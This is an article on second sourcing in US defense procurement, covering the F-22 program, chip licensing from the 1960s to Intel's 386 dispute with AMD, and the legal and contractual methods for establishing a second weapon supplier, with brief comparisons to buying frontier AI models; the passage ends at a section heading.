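# Keeping Several Suppliers in Defense Procurement: Second Sourcing, Consolidation and the Case of Frontier AI

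## Why militaries end up with one supplier, and what a second one is for

Second sourcing is the practice of having more than one company able to supply the same item, or a different item that does the same job. Militaries have used it for chips, missiles, engines and rockets. It is less common than one might expect because, for many major weapons, no second company exists until a government pays to create one. The United States has sometimes paid for a second supplier and at other times let suppliers merge until two or three remained for a whole class of weapon. Most of the evidence is American because US programs are the best documented. The question of whether to keep several suppliers now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A state may want several of them so that it has a choice when it buys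 and so that one fault does not affect every system it runs.

### How a weapons market narrows

*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Pentagon's industrial policy office, contrasts defense with commercial markets, where a company decides what to build, pays to develop it and sells to anyone who wants it. In defense, the buyer sets the requirements, provides most of the development money and negotiates the price on the basis of costs. That buyer faces a few sellers, and often only one once production begins. If the buyer cancels, foreign sales are the seller's only remaining demand. The military also cannot credibly promise to keep buying, because Congress must approve each year's defense program.

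Developing a major weapon can cost tens of billions of dollars. Private investors are unlikely to risk that much on a product with one possible customer, so the government pays, and it usually pays to finish only one design. Production runs have also shrunk. The US Army once kept more than 12,000 tanks, each lasting about 20 years, so it needed about 600 new ones a year, which might keep two factories busy. In 1997, when it bought its last new M1 Abrams tanks, it bought 62, barely enough to justify one factory.

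The firm that gets the work then pulls ahead of the others. Its unit cost falls as its cumulative output grows, a pattern economists call the learning curve. Practice explains part of the fall, but Dominy and colleagues attribute most of it to the firm's investment in cheaper ways of building. A newcomer starts at the top of the curve, where unit cost is highest, and has to buy its own tooling.

The newcomer also needs the technical data package, which contains the drawings, specifications and process instructions for the item. In the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), officials complained that companies had used their rights over such data to limit competition and create "vendor-lock", in which a buyer depends on one supplier because switching would take too much time or money. Even a buyer with a right to the data may get little help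 from the supplier. When the Navy brought in Pratt & Whitney to build General Electric's F404 fighter engine, General Electric had little incentive to write detailed instructions for a rival. A company with good drawings must still pass qualification, the tests and inspections required before the military may buy its product for use.

Meanwhile, the firms that lost the original contest gradually leave the business, because new programs are rare and a firm cannot keep designers and machinists idle until the next one. Dominy and colleagues noted that after Lockheed Martin's team beat Boeing's for the F-35 fighter in October 2001, nine years passed without another fighter development contract. The field can also narrow to one firm during the design contest itself. The Sentinel, a new intercontinental missile, became a sole-source program in 2019 after Boeing decided not to bid, according to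 Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*.

The government therefore has to pay for a competitor. *Competition in Weapon Systems Acquisition* (Boger and Nussbaum, 1990) collects papers on the cost of doing so. One, by Boger and two colleagues, starts from the point that a supplier of major weapons must invest heavily before it can sell anything. Whether a company makes that investment may depend on how much of the risk the government will carry.

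### From seven teams to one

The F-22 fighter program followed the usual path from several competitors to one supplier. The contest began in 1985 with proposals from seven teams of contractors, which reportedly each spent about $100 million of their own money. The Air Force picked two, Lockheed and Northrop, and gave each a fixed-price contract of about $700 million to build prototypes. Lockheed's team won. Northrop wrote off $73 million in 1989 and $66 million in 1990.

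From then on, the government bought the aircraft from one company, negotiating a contract for each yearly batch, or lot. Lot 5, the first at the full production rate, covered 24 aircraft and came in 2004, nineteen years after the contest opened. Lot 6, for another 24, followed in 2005. In programs of this type, the government can keep signing yearly contracts for as long as 20 years.

What a second source might change depends on how the government and the company set the price. Under a firm fixed-price contract, the company keeps whatever it saves. A fighter takes two to three years to build, so nobody knew the actual cost of Lot 5 until about 2007 or 2008, and the government could first use that figure when it negotiated Lot 7 or Lot 8. In an invented example, the parties agree on $150 million an aircraft, and the company then finds a way to build it for $10 million less than they had assumed.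 If two lots of 24 aircraft go through at the old price, the company gains $480 million, minus what it spent on the improvement. After that, the price drops and the government collects the saving. The company can make this gain while obeying the law that requires it to certify its cost data as current and complete, because the actual cost of a lot isn't known until the next one or two have been priced.

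Economists call such profit, above what a competitive market would allow, a rent. It seems to be a reason to add a second supplier, but Dominy and colleagues conclude that doing so could also discourage innovation. They follow the economist William Rogerson, who in 1989 described production profits as a prize for innovation. Seven teams spent their own money in 1985 because the winner could expect years of uncontested sales. A government that splits production between two companies makes the prize smaller for each, and may get less inventive proposals next time.

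The argument is plausible but little tested. Dominy and colleagues found no empirical work on how much of the profit from production turns into better weapons later. They also found virtually no direct evidence that competition for development contracts holds down development costs, because the Pentagon almost never awards one without competition, which leaves few cases for comparison. The case for a single producer therefore rests on an incentive that nobody has measured well, as does part of the case against one.

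A buyer with one producer can still order fewer units or look for a near substitute. In 2005 the radio maker Harris was on the losing side of a contest for one version of a new family of military radios. It carried on with its own money and developed the Falcon III, which lacked some of the planned radio's functions but was ready sooner. The Army and Marines bought it in large numbers. Harris had a head start because it already made tactical radios and the government had given the industry the common software architecture. No company is likely to develop a rival to the F-22 with its own money.

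About 90 percent of the Pentagon's contract actions are competitive, meaning that two or more companies made offers, according to its own figures. Those contract actions typically account for only 50 to 60 percent of the money it spends on contracts. In the portfolios that include major weapons and electronics, the competitive share of spending has ranged from 15 to 40 percent. Department of Defense officials attributed the low figures partly to programs like the F-22, in which a company won the first contract against rivals and later contracts extend that work without competition.

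### Sole source and single source

A sole source is the only company able to supply an item, while a single source is the company a buyer has chosen although others could supply it. American federal procurement rules do not make this distinction. According to *Sole source and single source justifications*, by the consultancy Redstone GCI, they define a "sole source acquisition" as one in which the agency solicits and negotiates with only one source, and they do not define a single source. The legal label therefore describes how an agency bought an item, so a count of sole-source awards is a poor guide to how many items have only one possible maker.

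A buyer with a single source can ask another company for an offer, though it may have to pay for new testing and retraining, while a buyer with a sole source must first create a second supplier. An agency that runs one developer's AI model while comparable ones are on sale has a single source. It would have a sole source only if the other developers closed, fell far behind or refused to sell. A single source can also become a sole source, for example when a competitor that nobody buys from shuts its production line.

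### Four purposes, and two kinds of second source

Governments give at least four distinct reasons for wanting another supplier, and an arrangement that meets one can fail another completely.

American officials have most often cited price as the reason for having a second supplier. Under dual sourcing, the government buys an item from two companies during the same period, and they bid each year for shares of the order. Usually this is a split buy, in which the better offer gets the larger share and the other company gets enough to keep its production line open. Each company then has a rival that can take work from it, whereas the F-22's buyers had no rival supplier to turn to. But the second line costs money to set up, and because each company makes fewer units, its costs fall more slowly with experience. Dominy and colleagues thought savings unlikely where costs fall steeply with experience,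 set-up costs are high, or quantities are low or uncertain.

Capacity is a wartime concern. Two lines can usually expand output faster than one, and in peacetime the second may look like waste.

A second supplier in another location can also keep delivering when a strike, hurricane, fire or bankruptcy stops the first. This purpose conflicts with getting the lowest price, because the buyer has to pay to keep the losing bidder in business. A buyer who cared only about price would eventually give the whole order to the cheaper bidder, and some programs do end with a winner-take-all contract for the remaining units.

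The last purpose of a second source is protection against a design fault, which requires an independent design. A licensed copy is made by a second company from the first company's design, so it reproduces any weakness in that design. An independent design does the same job but comes from separate engineering work. Pratt & Whitney's version of the F404 fighter engine was a copy, built to General Electric's drawings. For the F-15 and F-16, the Air Force was unhappy with the reliability of Pratt & Whitney's F100, so it brought in an independent design, General Electric's F110, which derived from the engine of the B-1 bomber. It ended up with more reliable engines and better warranties from both companies.

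| Purpose | Licensed copy | Independent design |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price | Can serve it: two companies bid to make the same item | Can serve it, but someone must pay for a second development |
| More capacity | Serves it, if parts suppliers can expand too | Serves it, on the same condition |
| Continuity if one supplier stops | Serves it, if the plants and key parts are separate | Serves it, on the same condition |
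| Protection against a design fault | Does not serve it: both versions carry the fault | Needed for it, and works only as far as the designs really differ |

A second plant building the same design offers some protection against bad workmanship, since a badly set machine in one plant does not affect the other. It cannot prevent correlated failure, in which things fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, usually from a shared cause. An independent design lowers that risk but does not remove it, since two engineering teams may work from the same mistaken requirement or buy the same defective part.

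Shared parts also put continuity of supply at risk. The Pentagon's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* describes some components as single points of failure and lists solid rocket motors, sensors, fuses and control systems as recurring causes of delay. If two missile makers depend on the same motor plant, having both does not protect the military's supply when that plant shuts down.

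Another purpose Dominy and colleagues list is keeping enough companies in practice to compete for the next weapon. An independent design serves this purpose better than a copy because it keeps in work both a second factory and a second team of designers, who will be needed for the next competition.

### From chip licences to a two-source rule

American policy has alternated between these aims for about sixty years. In the 1960s and 1970s, the military required its chip suppliers to arrange domestic second sources for interchangeable parts, and companies shared designs and manufacturing know-how with one another. A large part of the motive was to avoid interruptions in supply.

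By the 1980s the debate over second suppliers was mostly about price. In 1965 Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, had told a congressional committee of evidence that bringing in a competitor saved 25 percent or more on items previously bought from one company, and officials repeated the figure for two decades. Press stories about $640 toilet covers and $436 hammers added to the pressure for competition. Congress passed the Competition in Contracting Act in 1984, and the services set up second producers for missiles and engines. The papers that Boger and Nussbaum gathered at the end of the decade were already divided over whether the savings were real.

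After the Cold War, defense budgets fell, the up-front cost of a second producer became harder to justify, and companies merged. By the Pentagon's count, the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, the firms that contract directly with the government for whole systems, fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s.

Interest in second sources returned in the 2020s, this time more for capacity and continuity than for price. The war in Ukraine consumed some munitions faster than American factories could replace them. The reforms of November 2025 included a two-source rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *Defense Acquisition System Reforms* (2025) summarizes it as a requirement for at least two qualified sources for critical components, meant to reduce vendor lock. Breaking Defense's *Multi sourcing, MOSA and producibility form next level defense acquisition reform* (2026) gives much the same account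 but uses the phrase "critical program content".

Arms Control Today describes a looser commitment, under which programs must keep competing suppliers at least up to initial production "where affordable and appropriate", and service officials may waive the requirement. A program that keeps two companies only until production starts could still leave the government with one seller for the next 20 years.

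## Licensed second sources for chips, from the 1960s to Intel's 386

The two-source rule of 2025 has a precedent. From the 1960s, the American military asked its chip suppliers to provide second sources for their chips. Suppliers usually did this by licensing a competitor, and they often helped it build the chip. Computer companies later made the same demand. The practice broke down in the mid-1980s, when Intel decided to be the only maker of its 386 microprocessor, the main processing chip in a personal computer.

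### What the military required

A guidance computer designed around one particular chip cannot easily use a different one. If the chip's only maker has production trouble or leaves the business, the weapon may be late. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, gives this as the reason the military required its suppliers to develop a second source, meaning a domestic company able to make an electronically and functionally identical part.

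It is less clear how formal or general the requirement was. Mowery calls it a policy, but he cites no regulation and does not say what share of chips it covered. The research group Employ America makes the stronger claim that under "second source" contracts, at least two firms had to produce any chip the Department of Defense bought. That cannot have applied to every new chip from its first day, because one company has to make a chip before another can copy it.

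Jack Carsten described a looser practice in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008). He entered the industry in 1965, when almost all of its sales were military, and later ran Intel's components group. In his account, several companies would bid to supply the same circuit, and patents were no obstacle because a military contractor needed no licence. (Under federal law, a patent owner can claim compensation from the government but cannot stop the work.) Sellers wanted "as many paper sources as you could find but no real sources", he said, so a seller would persuade a competitor to publish a data sheet for the seller's chip, then try to make sure the competitor never shipped any.

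Second sourcing was most likely a common condition of military contracts that individual programs enforced with varying strictness. If every military buyer had inspected a working second factory before ordering, second sources that existed only on paper would have been useless. There is no good evidence that one rule covered every chip.

The buyers worried mainly about supply. Ted Jenkins, another of the executives, recalled that early chips were unreliable and that Fairchild, a leading maker, had a serious problem with microscopic cracks in its military parts. Neither customers nor manufacturers could forecast their volumes well, so shortages were common. Price mattered less because military chips had to work over a wider range of temperatures and sold at a premium anyway.

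### How a design moved to a second factory

The first step in a transfer was securing patent rights. By the early 1980s a company might need rights to 100 or even 1,000 patents to make one chip, according to Tom Dunlap, Intel's former general counsel. Companies therefore cross-licensed, letting each other use their patents. This practice dated from 1956, when AT&T, which owned the basic transistor patents, settled an antitrust suit with the government. AT&T then licensed those patents at nominal rates to any company that wanted them and asked for access to the licensees' own patents in return. Mowery notes that this linked all of the industry's patents through AT&T.

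A patent licence gave a company permission to make a chip but not the masks, the patterns used to print the circuit onto silicon layer by layer. Without the masks, a company could reverse-engineer a finished chip, but its copy might behave slightly differently. Customers for the 8085, an Intel processor of the 1970s, wanted a "true second source" that used the exact same mask set, so Intel transferred its technology to competitors.

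The masks were not enough either, because a chip's layout depended on the factory that would make it. Kuan and West (2020), in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, explain that each company's design files at the time worked only with its own manufacturing process. The first company therefore also had to share process knowledge, such as how it deposited and etched each layer. For weapons, much of this information belongs in the technical data package.

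The second company then made trial batches and tested samples against the original specification. It also had to develop its own test procedures and fit the part into its production schedule, and Jenkins cited this work as one reason Intel later turned down chips from a partner. The customer could use the second source only after running its own qualification tests, which for a military part included heat, cold and vibration.

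### Why a company would license a rival

When the military was nearly the only customer for chips, it could insist on a second source. But chip makers also licensed competitors to make their commercial products, and two economics papers from the late 1980s explain why that could be profitable.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) starts from the buyer's set-up costs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a computer maker expects to earn $150 on each machine before paying for the processor. It must also spend the equivalent of $60 a machine on circuit boards and software that work with only one company's chip. The chip costs $40 to make, and the seller promises to charge $70, which would leave the computer maker $20 ahead. But once the computer maker has spent the $60, it would rather pay anything up to $150 than abandon the machine, so the seller has a strong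 incentive to raise the price. A computer maker that foresees this chooses another chip, and the seller earns nothing. If a licensed rival will sell the same chip and competition keeps the price at $70, the original seller loses some of the sales but earns $30 on each chip it does sell.

The competition can even start later, so the first company has the market to itself for a while. Farrell and Gallini find that the commitment is profitable when the buyer's set-up costs are large. When they are small, the seller can typically earn as much without it. For example, a low introductory price might cover those costs.

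A long-term contract could also hold down the price, but it cannot easily secure quality. In the model in Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987), buyers care about both, but the parties can write only the price into a contract, so a single seller's promise of quality is not credible. Two sellers have to compete on quality. Because buyers know this, total demand for the product rises, possibly by enough to make licensing profitable for the licensor even though the industry's costs go up. Chip buyers worried most about prompt delivery, which is a kind of quality in this sense.

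Both papers are theoretical, although Shepard based some features of her model on the semiconductor industry. The Intel executives gave much the same reasoning from experience. Dunlap said Intel expected more computer makers to adopt its processors if a second source existed, giving it a smaller share of a much larger market. This reasoning also explains the problem with paper sources, which never shipped chips and so could not hold down prices or fill late orders. A buyer who discovered this had no reason to trust the seller.

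### Intel, AMD and IBM

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) began as a second source for military chips. In the 1970s it reverse-engineered Intel's 8080, an early microprocessor, and sold its own version. The two companies signed a licence in 1976. It covered Intel's microcode, according to The Independent's *Intel wins chip copyright case*. Microcode is the small program inside a processor that controls how it carries out each instruction. AMD later made the 8085 with Intel's help. About a dozen companies worldwide made that chip, some with Intel's help and some with only a patent licence.

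Intel had less success with second sources for the 8086, introduced in 1978. It persuaded Mostek, a Texas company, to make the chip, and Siemens and Fujitsu also agreed to. In late 1980 Mostek's chief executive telephoned Carsten to say that Intel had never really helped and that Mostek was leaving to make Motorola's competing 68000. Siemens and Fujitsu could not build the 8086 even with Intel's help, so Intel had no working second source. AMD was by then making and advertising processors from another competitor, Zilog.

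IBM had meanwhile chosen the 8088, a cheaper variant of the 8086, for its first personal computer. Dave House, who took over Intel's microprocessor business from Carsten in 1983, thought the 8088 appealed to IBM in large part because it worked with older support chips, which were cheap and already made by several companies.

The panel disagreed about when IBM demanded a second source for the processor. Carsten remembered that IBM's purchasing department wanted a domestic second source that could deliver, refused to let the computer go into production without one, and kept a rival design with the Motorola chip in reserve. House remembered that the design team in Florida worked outside the purchasing department's control, and that the department applied pressure only after the computer had become a success. The dates fit House's account better, since IBM launched the computer in August 1981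 and Intel and AMD signed their agreement in 1982.

If House is right, the commitment theory fits IBM less well. IBM had already spent its set-up costs, so the AMD licence cannot have persuaded it to adopt the chip. Its influence would have come from the large orders it had yet to place and its freedom to choose another processor for its next machine. The theory works better for other computer makers, which were still choosing. The Los Angeles Times (1990) also described the demand as coming from computer companies in general, "notably" IBM.

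In either account the demand came from commercial customers. None of the four executives described the military as having any role in the 1982 agreement beyond originating the custom of second sourcing. The military had wanted an identical domestic part so that its weapons programs would not stall. IBM's purchasing department wanted something very similar, but for a commercial product and on its own authority. In 1983 Intel also licensed IBM to make Intel's processors for IBM's own computers, a right few customers could have used, and in return IBM agreed to buy a certain percentage of its requirements from Intel.

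The 1982 agreement with AMD was meant to replace one-off deals with a regular exchange. Intel would mostly design processors, AMD would mostly design the support chips around them, and each would make the other's products. A formula gave each chip points based on the design effort it took, and the companies would swap chips of equal value. AMD had nothing to swap for the 8086, so it paid cash and royalties. By 1984 it still had no product that Intel wanted, so Intel lent it points to make the next two processors, the 186 and 286. In return, AMD would pay higher royalties until it had repaid the loan.

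Carsten saw only later that the formula gave AMD a reason to design large, complicated chips, because it rewarded complexity and Intel had no right to approve the specifications. Intel wanted small, cheap chips. House asked Jenkins's group whether it would use AMD's chips if they were free, and the group said no. AMD's negotiators thought Intel was rejecting good products because it had not designed them itself.

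### The 386

Intel introduced the 386 in October 1985. The chip ran software written for the earlier processors and could address far more memory at once. Carsten argued for passing the 386 to AMD, House argued against it, and Intel's president, Andy Grove, sided with House. Dunlap recalled, however, that Intel did make AMD an offer in 1985, when the 386 was not yet selling well, and that AMD turned it down.

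Several things had changed since 1982. IBM planned to build its own faster version of the 286 and showed little interest in the 386, so its purchasing department wasn't pressing for a second source. Compaq, a maker of IBM-compatible computers, built a machine around the 386 without waiting for IBM. To reassure customers about supply, Intel made the chip in two of its own factories, which House called an "internal second source". In a dispute between Intel and the Japanese company NEC, American judges ruled that copyright protected microcode, the program inside the chip. A competitor with a patent licence could no longer copy that program, and rewriting it while keeping exact compatibility was difficult.

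Set-up costs had also fallen. A computer maker moving from the 286 to the 386 could keep its old software, so it took a smaller risk than the first buyers of the 8086 had. Farrell and Gallini expect a seller in that situation to manage without committing to a second source. A less benign explanation is that computer makers and their customers now owned so much software for Intel's processors that switching had become expensive, and Intel no longer needed to reassure them. Both probably played a part. Carsten thought Intel's decision would have been a disaster if a rival processor had become the industry standard.

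AMD went to court in 1987 to force Intel into arbitration, Tech Monitor later reported. The arbitrator, a retired judge named Barton Phelps, found fault with both companies. In 1990 he largely accepted Intel's argument that AMD had not kept its side of the exchange. He also held Intel in breach over a display chip that AMD had promised, because, according to Tech Monitor, there was no evidence that Intel had ever tried to negotiate the chip's performance specifications. In 1992 he awarded AMD rights to the 386 technology.

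AMD had not waited for the award before selling 386 chips. The Independent reported that it sold more than 2 million containing Intel's microcode in a single year. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Revokes AMD Rights to 386 Technology* (1993) reported that an appeals court then threw out the award. The state supreme court restored it by four votes to three on December 30, 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Suffers New Setback in Latest Court Decision on Arbitration Case* (1994) reported that the ruling would probably have little effect on the market because the industry had moved on to newer chips. The companies were also fighting over the 486, and court findings reproduced in AMD's *Form 10-Q* show that a 1994 trial depended partly on how one paragraph of the 1984 amendment limited AMD's right to copy part of that chip.

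AMD's contractual claim to be a second source for the 386 was therefore not settled until nine years after the chip's introduction. The agreement would have given little protection to a customer who relied on it for continuity of supply, except that AMD was willing to ship while its rights were in doubt.

### Did the military's shrinking share end the practice?

The military quickly lost its dominance of the chip market. The table uses Mowery's figures for sales of integrated circuits (chips that combine many transistors) in the United States. "Government" includes NASA and other civilian agencies as well as the military. The last column multiplies total sales by the government's share.

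| Year | Total US sales ($ million) | Government share | Computer industry share | Implied government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 35% | 43 |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 44% | 149 |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 36% | 241 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 37.5% | 208 |

The government did not stop buying chips. Its purchases grew about sixtyfold between 1962 and 1974, but everyone else's grew much faster.

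The military's declining leverage over chipmakers does not explain why second sourcing ended, because the timing does not fit. Government buyers already took less than half of the chips by 1969, and the practice spread during the following decade. Carsten recalled that IBM, Honeywell, General Electric and other computer makers picked it up from the military and often made several sources a condition of choosing a chip. Intel signed its most ambitious agreement with AMD four years after the government's share had fallen to 10 percent.

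Commercial buyers had taken over the military's role in demanding second sources, and second sourcing ended for Intel's main product when the most important of these buyers stopped pressing for it. The military bought too small a share of chips to have a say in Intel's decision about the 386, but that doesn't explain why Intel made the decision in 1985 and not in 1978. Buying power does matter, since a military that still bought half of all processors might well have forced Intel to license AMD, but commercial buyers held that power for most of this period.

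The Pentagon also tried to regain influence by paying for research. In 1980 it began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program, when commercial development was beginning to outpace the government's efforts, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten. Mowery concludes that the program failed to meet its objectives because commercial products dominated the market by then. The problem has grown since. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) reports that the department needs many kinds of chips in small numbers, while a single consumer chip can cost up to a billion dollars to develop and requires a very large market. A government that wanted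 AI developers to license one another would likewise have to consider how much of their revenue it provides.

### Whether licensing helped new companies

Mowery argues that second-source requirements helped new firms enter the chip industry and spread technical knowledge among them. Western European defense ministries gave most of their money to established suppliers, he writes, while the American military was willing to buy from companies such as Texas Instruments that had little or no record of supplying it. A second source made that less risky, because the program could turn to another company if the newcomer failed.

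The statistics give only weak support to the argument that second-source rules helped new firms enter the industry. In 1959 new firms received only 22 percent of federal research contracts in semiconductors but made 63 percent of sales. The first integrated circuits went on sale two years later, so these figures cannot measure the effect of second-source rules for them. Mowery credits the rules jointly with AT&T's patent licences and other influences. AMD is more direct evidence, since it entered the industry by making other companies' military chips and later competed with Intel, but one company does not show how many others would have entered without the rules.

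Fast growth also made adding a second producer cheaper for chips than for most weapons. Mowery cites estimates that the cost of making early semiconductors fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. When two companies split production equally, each is one doubling behind a single producer. But sales of integrated circuits grew about a hundredfold between 1962 and 1969, doubling roughly every year, so each company would have made up the difference in about a year. A missile program that buys a few hundred units annually may need many years to do the same.

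### Portable designs and shared faults

To avoid dependence on one chip maker, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, instead tried to make designs portable between factories. It built on work by Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Lynn Conway of the Xerox research center in Palo Alto. They wrote design rules that used proportions instead of fixed measurements, so a layout could work with more than one generation of manufacturing equipment. Mead's colleagues at Caltech created an open file format for masks. In a 1979 trial, 124 designs from 11 universities went out for fabrication, and the finished chips came back 29 days later. From 1981, a DARPA-funded service called MOSIS regularly placed such designs with factories that had spare capacity.

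Kuan and West argue that this work led to the later growth of contract chip factories, called foundries, and of the many companies that design chips without owning a factory. Their account relies on one industry's history and also cites other causes, including the Taiwanese government's funding of TSMC, which opened in 1987 as the first company to make only other firms' designs. Foundries let a military customer take its own design to another factory without asking a competitor of the first supplier for help. They did not give it a second source for Intel's processors, because Intel kept those designs to itself.

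A second factory reproduces any errors in the design it is given, whether the design is portable or a licensed copy. When AMD won its case in December 1994, Intel was dealing with a design flaw that made its Pentium processor get some divisions wrong, and a licensee using Intel's masks would have reproduced the flaw. According to House, AMD's later processors run the same software as Intel's but are different products that no longer fit the same socket. A customer who uses both has some protection against a design error in one of them, but must pay for a separate circuit board for each.

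## How a second maker of a weapon is set up

Intel could decide when to license its processors and when to stop. A missile maker has less freedom, because the government is usually its main customer and can make a second source a condition of buying. But federal agencies normally have to let every capable company compete for a contract, and the established maker will often win an open contest because experience has already lowered its costs. An agency that wants a second source therefore needs legal authority to exclude the first company from some of the work.

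### The authority to exclude a supplier

A 1947 law allowed the military to negotiate contracts with two suppliers so that both would be available in a national emergency or for industrial mobilization, the conversion of industry to war production. It was unclear whether the military could also do this just to get a lower price, according to *Cost Effectiveness Of Dual Sourcing For Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO examined 55 items that the services had identified as dual-sourced in 1981, and officials did not give price as the main reason for dual-sourcing any of them.

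The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 settled the question, with effect from April 1985. Its provision is now section 3203 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. An agency may hold a competition that excludes a particular company in order to establish or maintain an alternative source. The head of the agency must first determine that the exclusion would do at least one of the following:

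- increase or maintain competition and probably reduce overall costs, for this purchase or a later one
- serve national defense by keeping a supplier available for an emergency or mobilization
- serve national defense by establishing or maintaining an essential engineering, research or development capability at a university, another nonprofit institution or a federally funded research center
- ensure that a reliable source is continuously available
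- meet projected needs, based on a history of high demand
- meet a critical need for medical, safety or emergency supplies

An agency that relies on the cost ground must expect a saving, but the other grounds do not require one, so an agency can lawfully pay more for a supplier that adds wartime capacity. The ground for engineering capability covers only nonprofit institutions, so an agency could not use it to keep a commercial company's designers employed. Protection against a design fault is not a listed ground, though an agency could argue that an independent design makes supply more reliable.

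The detailed rules are in Part 6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. Under the 2025 rewrite, published as *FAR Overhaul*, the agency head or a designee must sign a written "determination and findings" for each contract action and cannot use one for a whole class of purchases. An agency that relies on the cost ground must estimate the saving and explain how it calculated it. Under another paragraph of the rewrite, these purchases need no separate determination, which seems to contradict the requirement. The Pentagon evidently still expects one, because its instructions include a sample form.

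Those instructions, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6*, allow an agency to exclude a company from all or part of a purchase. For example, an agency buying 10,000 radios might reserve 3,000 for companies other than the current maker and let everyone compete for the rest. Officials have to consider whether the excluded company might lose its ability to supply the item later. To justify an exclusion on cost grounds, they must discuss the costs of start-up, facilities and duplicate administration. To justify one on mobilization grounds, they compare present capacity with wartime needs and estimate how long a new source would take to reach the required output.

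The cost estimate depends heavily on how many units the military will buy. GAO confirmed that 27 of its 55 items were dual-sourced, and the buying offices could produce a cost study for only one, an aircraft component. Air Force analysts had concluded that buying the most probable quantity could lead to a loss of $600,000 to $4.6 million.

Pentagon contracting officers currently work from a new version of FAR Part 6 that has not been codified. The council that writes the FAR released the text on June 27, 2025, as *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025) records. Pentagon officers have had to use it since February 1, 2026, under a "class deviation", a standing instruction to depart from the codified rule. Formal rulemaking began only in June 2026, with the first four of 12 planned proposals, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).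 The six grounds come from the statute, so the council cannot remove them.

Under section 3204 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, an agency may also give follow-on work for a major system to the original supplier without competition if an award to another company would probably cause unacceptable delay or duplicate substantial costs that competition would not recover. Congress once tried to make the Pentagon decide early whether to use more than one supplier. The defense appropriations act for 1984 barred the Pentagon from using that year's money to begin full-scale development of a major weapon until it had given Congress either a plan for two or more production sources or a certification that it would buy too few units to justify them.

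### Buying the right to copy

If the government excludes a company from an order, a rival still needs the technical data package to fill it. The government can supply the package only if it has both the documents and the right to use them for manufacturing. In American defense contracts, the government generally gets broad rights to data from development it paid for, and much narrower rights where the company used its own money. It must also order delivery of the documents, because the rights are of little use without them.

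The best time for the government to buy data rights is before it chooses a developer, because each bidder knows it could lose the contract by asking a high price for its data. Afterwards only the winner can sell the data, and it knows the government wants the data to bring in a competitor, so it will want compensation for the sales it expects to lose.

Buying early has a drawback, because the design will change. GAO's list of the disadvantages of dual sourcing, drawn from buying offices and military studies, included delivery and performance problems when the design was not stable beforehand. The government can avoid this problem by negotiating an option at a fixed price at the start and exercising it once the design has settled.

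The buyer can also reduce the amount of data it needs by using a weapon made of modules with published interfaces. Another company can then make a module that fits without seeing the inside of the original, although someone has to pay for the separate design.

### Five methods

Even when the government has the data, it still has to get a new factory working. It can do this in five main ways, which programs often combine.

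| Method | Who pays | What passes between the companies | What qualification waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building from a technical data package | The government buys and checks the package, and often pays for tooling and tests | Drawings, specifications and process instructions, usually through the government | The new company has to work out whatever the documents omit |
| Directed licensing | The second company pays fees or royalties, which it recovers in its price | Patent rights, data and an agreed amount of help | The companies have to agree on terms, unless the first contract fixed them |
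| Leader-follower | The government pays the leader to teach, and usually pays the follower's start-up costs | Data, training and practical know-how | The leader sets much of the pace |
| Contractor team | The government pays through the development contract, and the companies often add their own money | Each partner's share of the design | Each partner has to learn to build the other's share |
| Subcontractor competition | The government pays through the prime contract, or the prime contractor pays | The prime contractor's data for one part | Each subcontractor's part has to pass its own tests |

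None of these methods has a standard qualification time. For the dual-sourced items that GAO confirmed, the newer supplier had been in production for an average of two years less than the longest-standing one, which is a rough guide. That gap includes any time the government spent deciding whether it wanted a second source. The average also excludes companies that never qualified, so it probably makes the process look more reliable than it was.

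A newly qualified company may still be too small or too expensive to compete. In 1981 the Navy bought 1,592 target detectors for the Sidewinder missile and gave half the order to the second source, although the original maker's price was about 3.5 percent lower. The Navy wanted to fill the newer factory so that it could expand to match the older one. At an average price of $5,912, splitting the order cost about $170,000 more than buying every detector at the lower price. The government sometimes has to pay for several such orders before it gets real competition.

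### Working from drawings or under a licence

The government can give a technical data package to almost any company without the original maker's cooperation, but the drawings do not contain everything the original workers know. In 1985 the Army chose Olin to compete with Honeywell in making 30-millimeter ammunition. Olin received Honeywell's data package and decided to make most of the parts itself, but only Honeywell made the fuse. Olin did not want to depend on its competitor, so it hired another firm, which lacked the expertise. The fuses did not work, the firm went bankrupt, and the Army lost $20 million on fuses it never received.

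A second supplier with a complete set of drawings can still fail if it runs out of money. GAO reported that when the Army tried to add a second source for a power supply it had been buying from one company, two new suppliers in succession got into financial difficulty and delivered nothing. The Army terminated both contracts for default.

Under directed licensing, the government has the developer license its design to another company. This can work well if the development contract already sets the royalty and how much technical help the developer must give the licensee. Chip licensees also needed such help. If the contract doesn't set these terms, the developer can refuse or ask for a very high fee, and the government is left having to buy data rights from a sole source.

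A royalty makes the original company more willing to cooperate, because it earns something on its rival's sales. It also weakens price competition. Suppose two companies can each build a guidance unit for $100,000, but the licensee has to pay the original company $5,000 on each one. The original company can charge almost $105,000 and still offer the lower price.

### Paying the first company to teach

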